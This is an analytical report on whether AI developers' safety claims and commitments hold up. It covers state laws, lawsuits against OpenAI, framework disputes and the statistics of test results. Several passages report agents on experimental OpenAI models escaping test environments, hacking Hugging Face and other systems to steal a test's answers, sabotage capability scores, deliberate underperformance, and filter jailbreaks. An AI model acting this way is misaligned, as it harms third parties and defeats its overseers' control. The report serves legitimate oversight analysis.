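Two states have passed laws about misleading statements on AI risk. The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) with New York's RAISE Act, which appears in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) and *Violations* (2026).

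| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Ban for every frontier developer | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, or how it manages that risk | The same |
| Further ban for large developers | Materially false or misleading statements about carrying out or complying with their own frameworks | The same |
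| Exception | Statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances | The same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can enforce it | Only the attorney general | The attorney general, and the act gives private parties no right to sue |

A frontier developer is one that trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large one also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. In both states, the penalty clause applies only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk would break the ban but face no fine under that clause.

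The bans are also narrower than they sound. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. Neither ban covers a false claim about how often a chatbot gives bad medical advice, although ordinary consumer law may.

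The exception covers a claim only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable. A developer that sincerely believed an untested claim would have acted in good faith, but a prosecutor could argue that making the claim without testing it was unreasonable. The reasonableness requirement is close to the FTC's demand for a reasonable basis.

The July 2025 version of California's bill, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in *SB 53* (2025), had the ban without the exception. Later amendments, which the Assembly committee lists, added the exception and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million. The committee had also proposed that, starting in 2030, an outside party audit each year whether developers followed their own plans, but the final law does not include this audit. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment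 in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment cut the penalties from $10 million and $30 million to the present amounts, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

For a company just above the revenue limit, a $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Several misleading statements could count as separate violations, and a finding that a company lied about catastrophic risk would presumably harm its reputation more than the fines would harm its finances. The law is weaker at detecting violations than at penalising them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticises it for having "no systematic way to verify compliance", which leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The incident reports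 that could expose a half-truth go to a state office and are exempt from California's public records law.

Another objection, from the discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, is that the ban encourages companies to say less about catastrophic risk, since silence can't be misleading. This is a real problem in interviews and blog posts, where companies don't have to say anything. It matters less in formal documents, because large developers must publish a framework and summarise their risk assessments with each new model. The good-faith exception also makes it safer for companies to give honest opinions that might turn out to be wrong.

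Congress could override both laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts (displaces) it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported one such proposal from the House in June. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a draft from Senate negotiators in September that would override state AI laws but also create a duty of care for AI companies. Neither draft has any effect unless Congress passes it, so anyone planning to rely on the state laws should check the status of both drafts. A federal law that displaced only AI-specific rules might leave in place the states' general consumer laws, which are the laws most states have used so far.

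### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the complaint alleges that they ignored internal and external warnings and released a product that encourages self-harm and violence "while falsely assuring users it was safe". The complaint also accuses the company of playing down ChatGPT's dangerous errors.

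In October, eight more states sued OpenAI under their own consumer protection laws. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that they accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing while the company undermined safety for profit. They also say the harms, including those from models that hacked other companies, were foreseeable. California filed its own suit in November over how OpenAI developed and tested advanced models, according to the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

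No court has tested any of these allegations. OpenAI responded to the October suits by saying it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It also said it was reviewing what it calls "misaligned models" and had found nothing close to the Hugging Face break-in, which came to light in July.

The states accuse OpenAI of implicitly assuring people that its testing was adequate. To prove this, they will have to show which statements gave people that belief. "Adequate" is close to puffery by itself, so their case will be stronger if they can find specific descriptions of tests that OpenAI didn't run or whose results it knew were bad. Florida's allegation about suppressed warnings, if true, would help show what the company knew.

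OpenAI's public reply deals more with whether ChatGPT is dangerous than with whether the company misled anyone. Fortune notes that all the allegations may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, though the states doubt that the current product is any safer. Better protections could affect what a court orders OpenAI to do next, but they wouldn't make an earlier statement true.

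### Whether a framework implies too much confidence

Collman, Rogero and Brewer think a framework as a whole implies an assurance, even before any particular sentence is considered. They reviewed five frameworks, published by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI between December 2023 and March 2025. Each company listed dangers it could foresee, chose tests for them and planned safeguards for models that reached a threshold. By presenting this as its plan for catastrophic risk, they argue, a company implies that the list covers everything important and that the tests would catch a dangerous model in time.

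Collman and colleagues think the evidence supports neither belief. A test shows the least a model can do, because someone may get more out of it later and a capable model might deliberately do badly. A model may also become dangerous in a way that nobody put on the list. None of the companies estimated the chance that it had missed something, or how much risk would remain after its safeguards. Collman and colleagues contrast this with NASA, which frequently publishes estimates of the probability of catastrophic failure.

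The essay's most useful method is to insert the words a company left out. Google DeepMind described safeguards for models that "pose risks of severe harm through misuse". The essay changes "pose" to "{we assess to} pose". Both versions lead to the same safeguards, but only the edited one makes clear that a dangerous model could get none because the company misjudged it.

The usual reply is that an imperfect plan is better than none. A company without a framework might take the same risks and tell nobody. A framework gives employees something to cite when a manager wants to skip a test, and gives outsiders a text to criticise. Collman and colleagues could compare five companies only because all five had published something. They partly agree with the reply, calling OpenAI's statement of how much risk it would accept "better than silence", though they thought the level far too high. California's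 lawmakers went further: they described publishing a framework as an industry best practice, found that some companies still reported too little, and made publication compulsory for large developers.

Collman and colleagues reply that society could put up with cars for over fifty years before the three-point seat belt because no crash could kill everyone. They believe AI could kill everyone, so an incomplete plan might not leave time for a better one.

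Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what officials would have done without the framework. If they would have stopped the work or imposed strict rules, a reassuring document could leave the public less safe, but if they would have done nothing, even a weak framework adds some information and pressure. California's experience offers evidence for both sides, since voluntary frameworks led to a law but the law lets companies choose most of the content.

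The criticism is right about what readers infer from some sentences, but too sweeping about the documents as a whole. A list of dangers doesn't imply that it is complete if the company clearly says it isn't. OpenAI's 2023 framework mentioned "unknown-unknowns", and Collman and colleagues gave it credit for that. Their demand that companies publish numerical best guesses and revise them is also harder to meet than it sounds. A figure such as "a 2% chance of catastrophe" would look like a measurement, and a company without a sound method for producing it would be making a precise claim with little substantiation.

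### Three sentences, tested

In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises a yearly outside review without implying that the reviewer makes sure the safeguards work. A reader who heard only that an independent party checks the company every year might assume this, but Anthropic states right next to the promise that the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The wording is dry, but an official or a buyer's lawyer would understand it. The hedge narrows the claim without contradicting it, because a check on procedure is still a check. Anyone can later ask whether the review took place, and nothing public suggests that Anthropic was hiding a fact that would change the meaning. If a salesperson shortened the promise to "independently reviewed every year", it would imply an assurance about the safeguards that Anthropic didn't give.

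A sentence in Anthropic's March 2025 policy, which Collman and colleagues quote, does worse. Anthropic promised to show convincingly that it was evaluating every threat model that posed a substantial risk. A threat model is a way in which someone or something could cause harm. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic wrote that highly persuasive AI was "not yet sufficiently understood to include in our current commitments". If the promise covered all dangers, this statement contradicts it. Anthropic could reasonably reply that the promise came in a passage about each capability threshold and may have meant only the threats related to that threshold. But it didn't say so in the sentence, and many reasonable readers would take the broader meaning. Under the FTC's approach, a company is responsible for that meaning too, so the sentence narrowly fails.

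Whether OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.3-Codex had "a layered safety stack designed to impede and disrupt threat actors" is misleading depends on where a person reads it. Most people would conclude that the safeguards work fairly well, despite the hedge "designed to". The hedge narrows the claim, which is at least partly checkable because OpenAI measured how often the monitor caught dangerous requests. When OpenAI published the sentence, it already knew that a British government team had developed a jailbreak in ten hours. The full system card includes that result, so the sentence isn't misleading there. On the separate web page with only the introduction, it is a half-truth for a buyer who wants to know how hard the safeguards are to beat.

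A prosecutor would still have difficulty with the sentence. The safeguards did impede attackers, since even that team needed ten hours. OpenAI also published the bad results the same day, which is good evidence of good faith. But a buyer doesn't have to prove anything in court, and can ask OpenAI for the test results before relying on the sentence.

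## Checking whether a commitment was kept

A company can word a promise carefully and then break it. To find out whether it did, a reader has to compare the text with the company's conduct, which takes five steps:

1. Fix the version: find the text that was in force on the day in question.
2. State the trigger, meaning the event that makes the commitment apply.
3. State the action due, including any deadline.
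4. Look for public evidence of the trigger and, separately, of the action.
5. Record the commitment as kept, broken or impossible to tell.

Companies and their critics often disagree about whether a commitment applied, so it helps to write down what triggers the commitment before looking at what the company did.

A commitment with a numerical trigger is quick to check. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI's framework of August 2025 ruled out releasing a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. Unless the framework contains that exception, the commitment counts as "broken". The charge is worth checking against xAI's own text, because Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, the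 watchdog group that accused OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex.

In a harder case from February 2026, Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode. Google's framework commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%, which looks like a material increase. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, Google first said the existing ones applied, then added that it had run more. If Google promised only to evaluate the model, and not to publish the results, outsiders cannot check whether it kept the commitment.

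Identifying the right version can also mean choosing between documents. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher considers it much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy. A company with two such documents could break its better-known policy while still following the one it published to satisfy the law.

### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

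*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checks whether companies kept the eight commitments introduced in July 2023, which 16 companies had joined a year later. It divides the commitments into 30 indicators, using their original wording. The commitment to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access.

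A company got a point for an indicator if its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. They attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments.

| What the study scored | Result |
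|---|---|
| Average of all 16 companies | 53% |
| OpenAI, the highest | 83% |
| Apple, the lowest | 13% |
| Average of the six Frontier Model Forum members | 74% |
| Average of the other ten companies | 41% |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% |

Some of these figures need careful interpretation. Half the companies didn't make audio or image models, so they met the commitment on marking such content without doing anything. The other eight averaged 84%. In one place, the paper also gives 22.9% as the average for protecting model weights, but the individual scores it describes fit an average of 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on that commitment.

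A zero means that the researchers found no adequate documentation. The company may have done nothing, or it may have done the work without publishing anything about it. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence, and a detailed account of how a company guards its weights could help someone steal them. So if a company publishes nothing about its insider-threat programme, the result for that programme is "impossible to tell".

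A company's silence is much stronger evidence of a broken commitment when the promised action is public. If a company promises to report a model's limitations and publishes nothing about them, it has broken its promise. OpenAI missed the points for reporting limitations and for detecting insider threats, and the missed points on limitations should count more against it. A reward programme for outsiders is almost as public, since it will attract few reports if outsiders can't find it.

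A point doesn't prove full compliance either. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company also did things that undercut them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The scores also can't show whether the pledge changed any company's behaviour. The 53% average is best read as the share of the promises for which companies could show some public evidence.

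### The clause on misalignment safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, when version 2 of its Preparedness Framework was in force. The framework's table of thresholds and responses lists four things OpenAI should do when a model is High for cybersecurity. One is to require safeguards that meet its High standard "against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment", which means large-scale use inside the company. Misalignment means that a model acts against its developers' intentions, for instance by deceiving them or getting round their controls.

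The Midas Project read the clause literally. It argued that the clause required the safeguards because OpenAI was treating the model as High, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place. The group added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

OpenAI answered in the system card it published with the model. It wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording "is ambiguous" and could suggest that any High cybersecurity model needs these safeguards. It said it had meant that they are needed when High capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The framework defines this autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

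The words "in conjunction with" do appear in the framework, but in another column of the table. For each threshold, the table has separate columns for the capability, the risk and the safeguards. In the risk column, OpenAI explains that a model with long-range autonomy that could bypass monitoring might undermine the company's control of all other risks. The safeguards column doesn't mention autonomy.

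Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the critics, objected that OpenAI was calling the criteria ambiguous instead of admitting that it hadn't followed its plan or updated it in time. Gallagher reports that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler also concluded that the language wasn't ambiguous.

### Which reading the text supports

OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the clause. The only risk from a misaligned model in that row of the table is the one that involves autonomy, and OpenAI calls its safeguards "risk-specific". Another table, on abilities that OpenAI is still studying, also supports this reading. Its potential response to long-range autonomy is to require a misalignment safeguards report if the model is High or Critical in any category. This entry would be unnecessary for cybersecurity if a High rating were always enough to require the report.

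The ambiguity also predates the event. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside review written when version 2 came out, lists misalignment safeguards as "probably" required for models with High cybersecurity capability. A note adds that they might be required only if the model also has long-range autonomy, and that "it's not clear". The reviewer calls OpenAI "very untrustworthy on AI safety", so is unlikely to be biased in its favour.

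But the wording of the safeguards column supports the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI included other conditions there, requiring misuse safeguards "for external deployment" and misalignment safeguards "for large-scale internal deployment". It could have added a condition about autonomy in the same way.

The appendix the clause refers to is even harder to reconcile with OpenAI's reading. It lists five claims OpenAI can use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient, including "Lack of Autonomous Capability". If the safeguards were required only for models with long-range autonomy, OpenAI could never use this claim for a model that needed them. The list makes sense if a High rating triggers the duty and OpenAI can then meet it by showing that the model isn't autonomous enough to be dangerous.

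The text therefore supports the Midas Project's reading fairly strongly. OpenAI's account of what it intended is believable, and the critics who saw no ambiguity overstated their case. But a condition that appears only in the explanation of a risk is a weak basis for limiting a requirement in the next column, especially when the company relying on it wrote both.

OpenAI had treated the model as High only as a precaution, so it could also have argued that the model hadn't definitely reached the threshold and that no duty had begun. Instead, it described the launch as "activating the associated safeguards", which makes the rating itself the trigger.

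### Testing for autonomy without a test

Even on OpenAI's reading, someone has to establish whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust evaluations for this and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests models on computer tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy on the proxy tests, and that internal experts agreed. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked it, since an earlier, weaker model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

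The system card contains evidence for both sides. Irregular, an outside security company, found that GPT-5.3-Codex often asked for hints or gave up, against its instructions, and had to be restarted, which isn't how a highly autonomous attacker behaves. But OpenAI thought the model's results in simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it produce new findings after tens of hours of analysis.

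Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1 on its sabotage tests, up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo instructed the models to commit sabotage in these tests, so the scores measure ability rather than inclination. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rely mainly on what a model can't do. OpenAI had made an argument of this kind about autonomy.

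OpenAI also handled uncertainty differently for the two abilities. For cybersecurity, it couldn't rule out High capability, so it assumed the model had it. For autonomy, it had no robust test and no evidence of the ability, so it assumed the safeguards weren't required. In the framework, OpenAI treats a single round of capability testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do. Applying the same caution to autonomy would have favoured putting the safeguards in place.

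Evidence about the action itself is clearer. OpenAI had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but reviewed the activity only afterwards. OpenAI said this monitoring couldn't prevent harm in a way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks".

| Step | The Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Version 2, April 2025 | The same |
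| Trigger | High for cybersecurity, with large-scale internal deployment | The same, plus long-range autonomy |
| Evidence of the trigger | OpenAI treated the model as High and used it internally | Only proxy tests and expert judgement |
| Action due | Safeguards against misalignment at the High standard | The same |
| Evidence of the action | Monitoring that OpenAI said fell short | The same |
| Result | Probably broken | Impossible to tell whether the duty applied |

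The left-hand result is only "probably broken" for two reasons. First, the framework doesn't define "large-scale", although OpenAI's published explanation relies on autonomy and doesn't claim that internal use was small. Second, OpenAI could have written an unpublished report arguing that the model lacked autonomy. But the appendix gives evaluations of long-range autonomy as the evidence for that claim, and OpenAI said it had no robust evaluations of this kind.

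### July 2026 and the Critical threshold

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI said the two models involved were the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026). The agents were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking.

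OpenAI's two frameworks define severe harm differently. The Preparedness Framework defines it as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The argument about the attack concerned the Preparedness Framework, because it defines the Critical threshold and contains OpenAI's promise to halt development.

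A model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack strategy against well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal.

Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, both thought the July models appeared to meet the definition. But Johnston noted that it was unclear whether the flaws the agents had exploited covered "all severity levels", and that the threshold might require a more serious kind, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system.

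That difficulty affects only the part of the definition about unknown flaws. The part about novel strategies has no such condition, so it provides a better argument that the models were Critical. OpenAI lists attacks that use previously unknown flaws as an example of novel operations, and Johnston said the agents had used several. But the framework doesn't define a "hardened" target, and outsiders can't easily tell whether Hugging Face was one.

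OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about whether the models had met the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI called Astra the first model it was designating as Critical, which implies that it had not given the July models that rating. OpenAI said Astra had no part in the attack, according to *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026). These statements indicate OpenAI's decision about the July models but not its reasons.

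OpenAI's September announcement makes an explanation more necessary. It describes the threshold as the ability to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It omits the phrase "of all severity levels", perhaps only to simplify the definition for the public. But if OpenAI applied the simpler version to Astra, Johnston's difficulty largely disappears, and OpenAI should say what the July models lacked. It is impossible to tell whether the July models reached Critical without OpenAI's test results.

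The promised action is also less demanding than it sounds. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. On its own, this wording would let work resume once OpenAI had written down those safeguards and controls, even if it hadn't put them in place. But the framework also requires Critical models to have sufficient safeguards during development, so a written specification wouldn't be enough for work to continue for long.

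eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, while it strengthened safeguards. OpenAI announced the pause about a month after the attack. The announcement doesn't establish whether OpenAI had halted development of the July models in the meantime, so a reader can't confirm the action either.

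In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical, and that prediction seems to have failed. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the rewrite was still under way on 18 August, two weeks before OpenAI rated Astra Critical. The November system card still used version 2's categories. OpenAI hadn't promised to finish the update in time, so it didn't break a commitment, but its plan for the most dangerous models was incomplete when it rated Astra Critical.

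The attack also revived the February dispute. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 High for cybersecurity, and the agents had acted alone for days. Johnston argued that this clearly showed long-range autonomy, which would require safeguards against misalignment even on OpenAI's reading. The framework doesn't settle the remaining question of whether a test counts as "large-scale internal deployment". Hundreds of agents took part, according to California, but OpenAI could argue that testing a model isn't deploying it.

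### California's suit over the attack

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experimental tests were strictly controlled and constantly overseen, and that its statements about its safeguards were misleading. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. It further accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies.

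Some of the state's best evidence is OpenAI's own account. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when the victim, Hugging Face, told it about the attack days later. That account implies that OpenAI wasn't constantly overseeing the test.

The outcome will still depend on what OpenAI promised. The complaint's introduction paraphrases the assurances, and the original wording may contain limits. In the February system card, for instance, OpenAI described a monitoring system "running over all internal Codex usage using standard scaffolds". Scaffolds are the software that lets a model use tools and carry out tasks. OpenAI also disclosed that this monitoring happened after the fact. An unmonitored experiment using a different scaffold would contradict a general promise of constant oversight, but not the system card's statement.

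The state says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Readers can't interpret that figure without a definition of loss of control, which could mean anything from a minor escape that harmed nobody to a serious attack on another company. The complaint does describe several serious cases, including access to foreign government databases with health information and a breach of OpenAI's own systems.

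Outsiders can't check the total number of incidents from public disclosures. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state alleges that OpenAI instead answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen" communications about selected incidents. No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, an outsider who counted only the incidents OpenAI made public would have badly underestimated the problem.

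OpenAI has responded mainly through statements to the press. In July, it called the attack "an unprecedented incident" and promised a review with outside advisers, overseen by a board committee, followed by a technical report. After California sued, it said it was working on misaligned model activity and that the case targeted a problem facing "every major AI lab", according to the summary in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). That reply might help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than its competitors, but it doesn't answer the charge of misleading the public, because OpenAI's assurances could be false even if every other lab had the same problem.

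There seem to be no reports that OpenAI had formally replied in court by early December. This means little so far, since California normally gives a defendant 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint.

A public-interest law group had already sued OpenAI over the attack in September, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents", as Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. The group claims that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. This is a stronger allegation than the one in California's complaint, which says that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs. A company that knew would have had much less excuse for continuing to reassure people.

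### Who can settle a dispute before release

Gallagher points out that no independent body can decide what a disputed clause means before a model is released. OpenAI and the critics of GPT-5.3-Codex could each publish their reading, but neither side could get a ruling before the release.

When it is unclear whether a model falls under OpenAI's framework, the company's Safety Advisory Group decides. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members, makes the final decisions and can act without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them, which is the closest thing to an appeal. Employees can report possible violations, but the framework gives outsiders no way to bring a case to the committee or the board.

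California's attorney general can enforce SB 53, but there has been no public decision on the February complaint. The November suit may not produce one either, because its title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The allegation that OpenAI broke its internal policies could lead a court to interpret the Preparedness Framework, but any such ruling would come long after the models were in use.

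Gallagher suggests learning from financial accounting. In the United States, an independent board supervised by a federal regulator, not the companies themselves, writes the accounting rules that auditors apply. A similar body for AI could define terms such as "large-scale internal deployment" and answer questions about them before a release. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to settle on the best standards, and that technologists should lead. An expert body could partly answer that objection by revising its definitions often, but it would have to keep up with companies that release models every few weeks.

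In the meantime, companies could take the simpler step of amending a commitment well before the release it affects. OpenAI published its interpretation of the misalignment clause on the day it released the model, when objections could no longer affect the decision to release it. If it had amended the clause a month earlier, critics could have argued that the new rule was too weak, and OpenAI could have answered them or changed its plans before the release.

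## What evidence each kind of claim needs

A company can keep every commitment in its framework and still be wrong about its safeguards. Its records may prove that it tested a model on time, but not that the test was good enough to support the company's claims about the model.

The safety claims in voluntary frameworks are mostly of five kinds. The table lists them roughly from the easiest to support to the hardest.

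| Claim | What would support it | What companies often offer | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A process exists | The written procedure, its start date and the person in charge of it | A sentence in a framework | Staff who should run the process have never heard of it |
| The company followed it | Dated records of each step, including cases where the process changed a decision | A statement that it did | A missing record, or a step that came after the release |
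| A safeguard works | Its failure rate against skilled attackers, in the setup that customers use | A description of the safeguard, or its score on the company's own examples | A bypass that works repeatedly |
| A model lacks a capability | Determined attempts to draw the capability out, and an explanation of why they failed | A low score on a substitute test | One clear success |
| The overall risk is acceptable | An estimate of the risk that remains, a limit set in advance, and the name of whoever accepted it | A judgement by the company's leaders | A serious danger missing from the estimate, or an estimate above the limit |

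A management system certificate supports the first kind of claim and perhaps the second, but a supplier may show it to a buyer who is asking about the third. "We have a rigorous testing programme" is a claim of the first kind, even if it appears under the heading "How we keep you safe".

The NTIA, the American agency that advises the president on telecommunications, says in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) that developers of AI systems "should be responsible for proving that those systems perform as claimed", and should keep proving it for as long as the systems are in use. This goes further than the legal duty of substantiation described earlier, which applies to what a company chooses to advertise.

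Even good records of a process don't show how carefully people followed it. David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and wrote in October 2026 that AI companies aren't being "nearly careful enough". Robinson thinks OpenAI's sprint from launch to launch leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. This is one former employee's account, but *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests, also warns that teams often run and review these tests under intense time pressure, which makes mistakes more likely. The mix-up over the Leaked Token scenario in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card may be a harmless example of such a mistake.

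### What a test without failures can show

A filter that blocks all 300 weapons questions in a test may still miss others. A filter that misses 1% of such questions would block all 300 about one time in twenty.

If each trial independently has a chance p of failure, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p, the bound is roughly 3/n.

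| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | About 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | About one in a million | 1 |

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. After 300 trials without a failure, the true rate may well be zero, but the results are also consistent with a rate of nearly 1%, and a company with a million users needs to know which. A single failure in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

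A careful report gives this range even when the score is perfect. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, tested 18 AI models on 136 groups of simple tasks. Most of the models could solve at least one task in every group, scoring 136 out of 136. The paper still reported a range of 97.3% to 100%, using a slightly more cautious formula than 3/n.

The calculation also assumes that someone notices every failure. Developers often use another AI model to grade the answers. If that grader misses half the failures, the real bound is twice as high.

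### Attackers and trials that resemble each other

Attackers violate the 3/n rule's assumption that questions are picked at random. If a filter fails on 1% of phrasings, someone who tries 300 different phrasings has about a 95% chance of getting past it at least once. They can then reuse the phrasing that worked or post it online, and the filter will fail nearly every time for anyone who copies it.

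Collman and colleagues write that covering 99% of a threat surface "can translate into a 1% rate of successful defense". That is too pessimistic for a filter backed by account bans, since an attacker may lose access after a few dozen attempts, but it is about right when failed attempts carry no penalty. A buyer therefore learns more about how well a filter resists attackers from the effort a break-in took than from its catch rate on a fixed list of questions. For example, the UK AI Security Institute needed ten hours to develop its jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex.

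Repeating a question can also add trials without adding information. If a tester asks 30 questions ten times each, and the model always gets the same result on a given question, the 300 trials give only as much information as 30, and the bound is 10% instead of 1%.

Something similar happened in one of the groups that Kelly and colleagues tested, which contained four versions of a spatial puzzle. Fifteen of the 18 models failed the same version, which produced 78 failures in 108 attempts. The other three versions produced 11 failures in total. A tester who left out the difficult version would have thought the models fairly reliable, and repeating the other three more times would not have corrected that impression.

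The effect is usually milder. Among the 12 best models, results on similar prompts had a correlation of 0.09 to 0.20. With groups of four and a correlation of 0.2, 300 trials give about as much information as 300 / (1 + 3 × 0.2) ≈ 188 independent ones, so the bound rises from 1% to about 1.6%. Readers can make this correction only if the developer reports which trials resemble each other.

### Being able to do something and doing it reliably

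*Humanity's First Exam* has 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts are in groups of four, each with an original and three variants that need the same skill. Every model answered every prompt six times. Kelly and colleagues used those answers to calculate how often a model would get at least one answer right in 16 attempts at a group (four per prompt), and how often it would get all 16 right.

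| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in 16 | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time. Small differences between models also became large. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind when every try had to be right.

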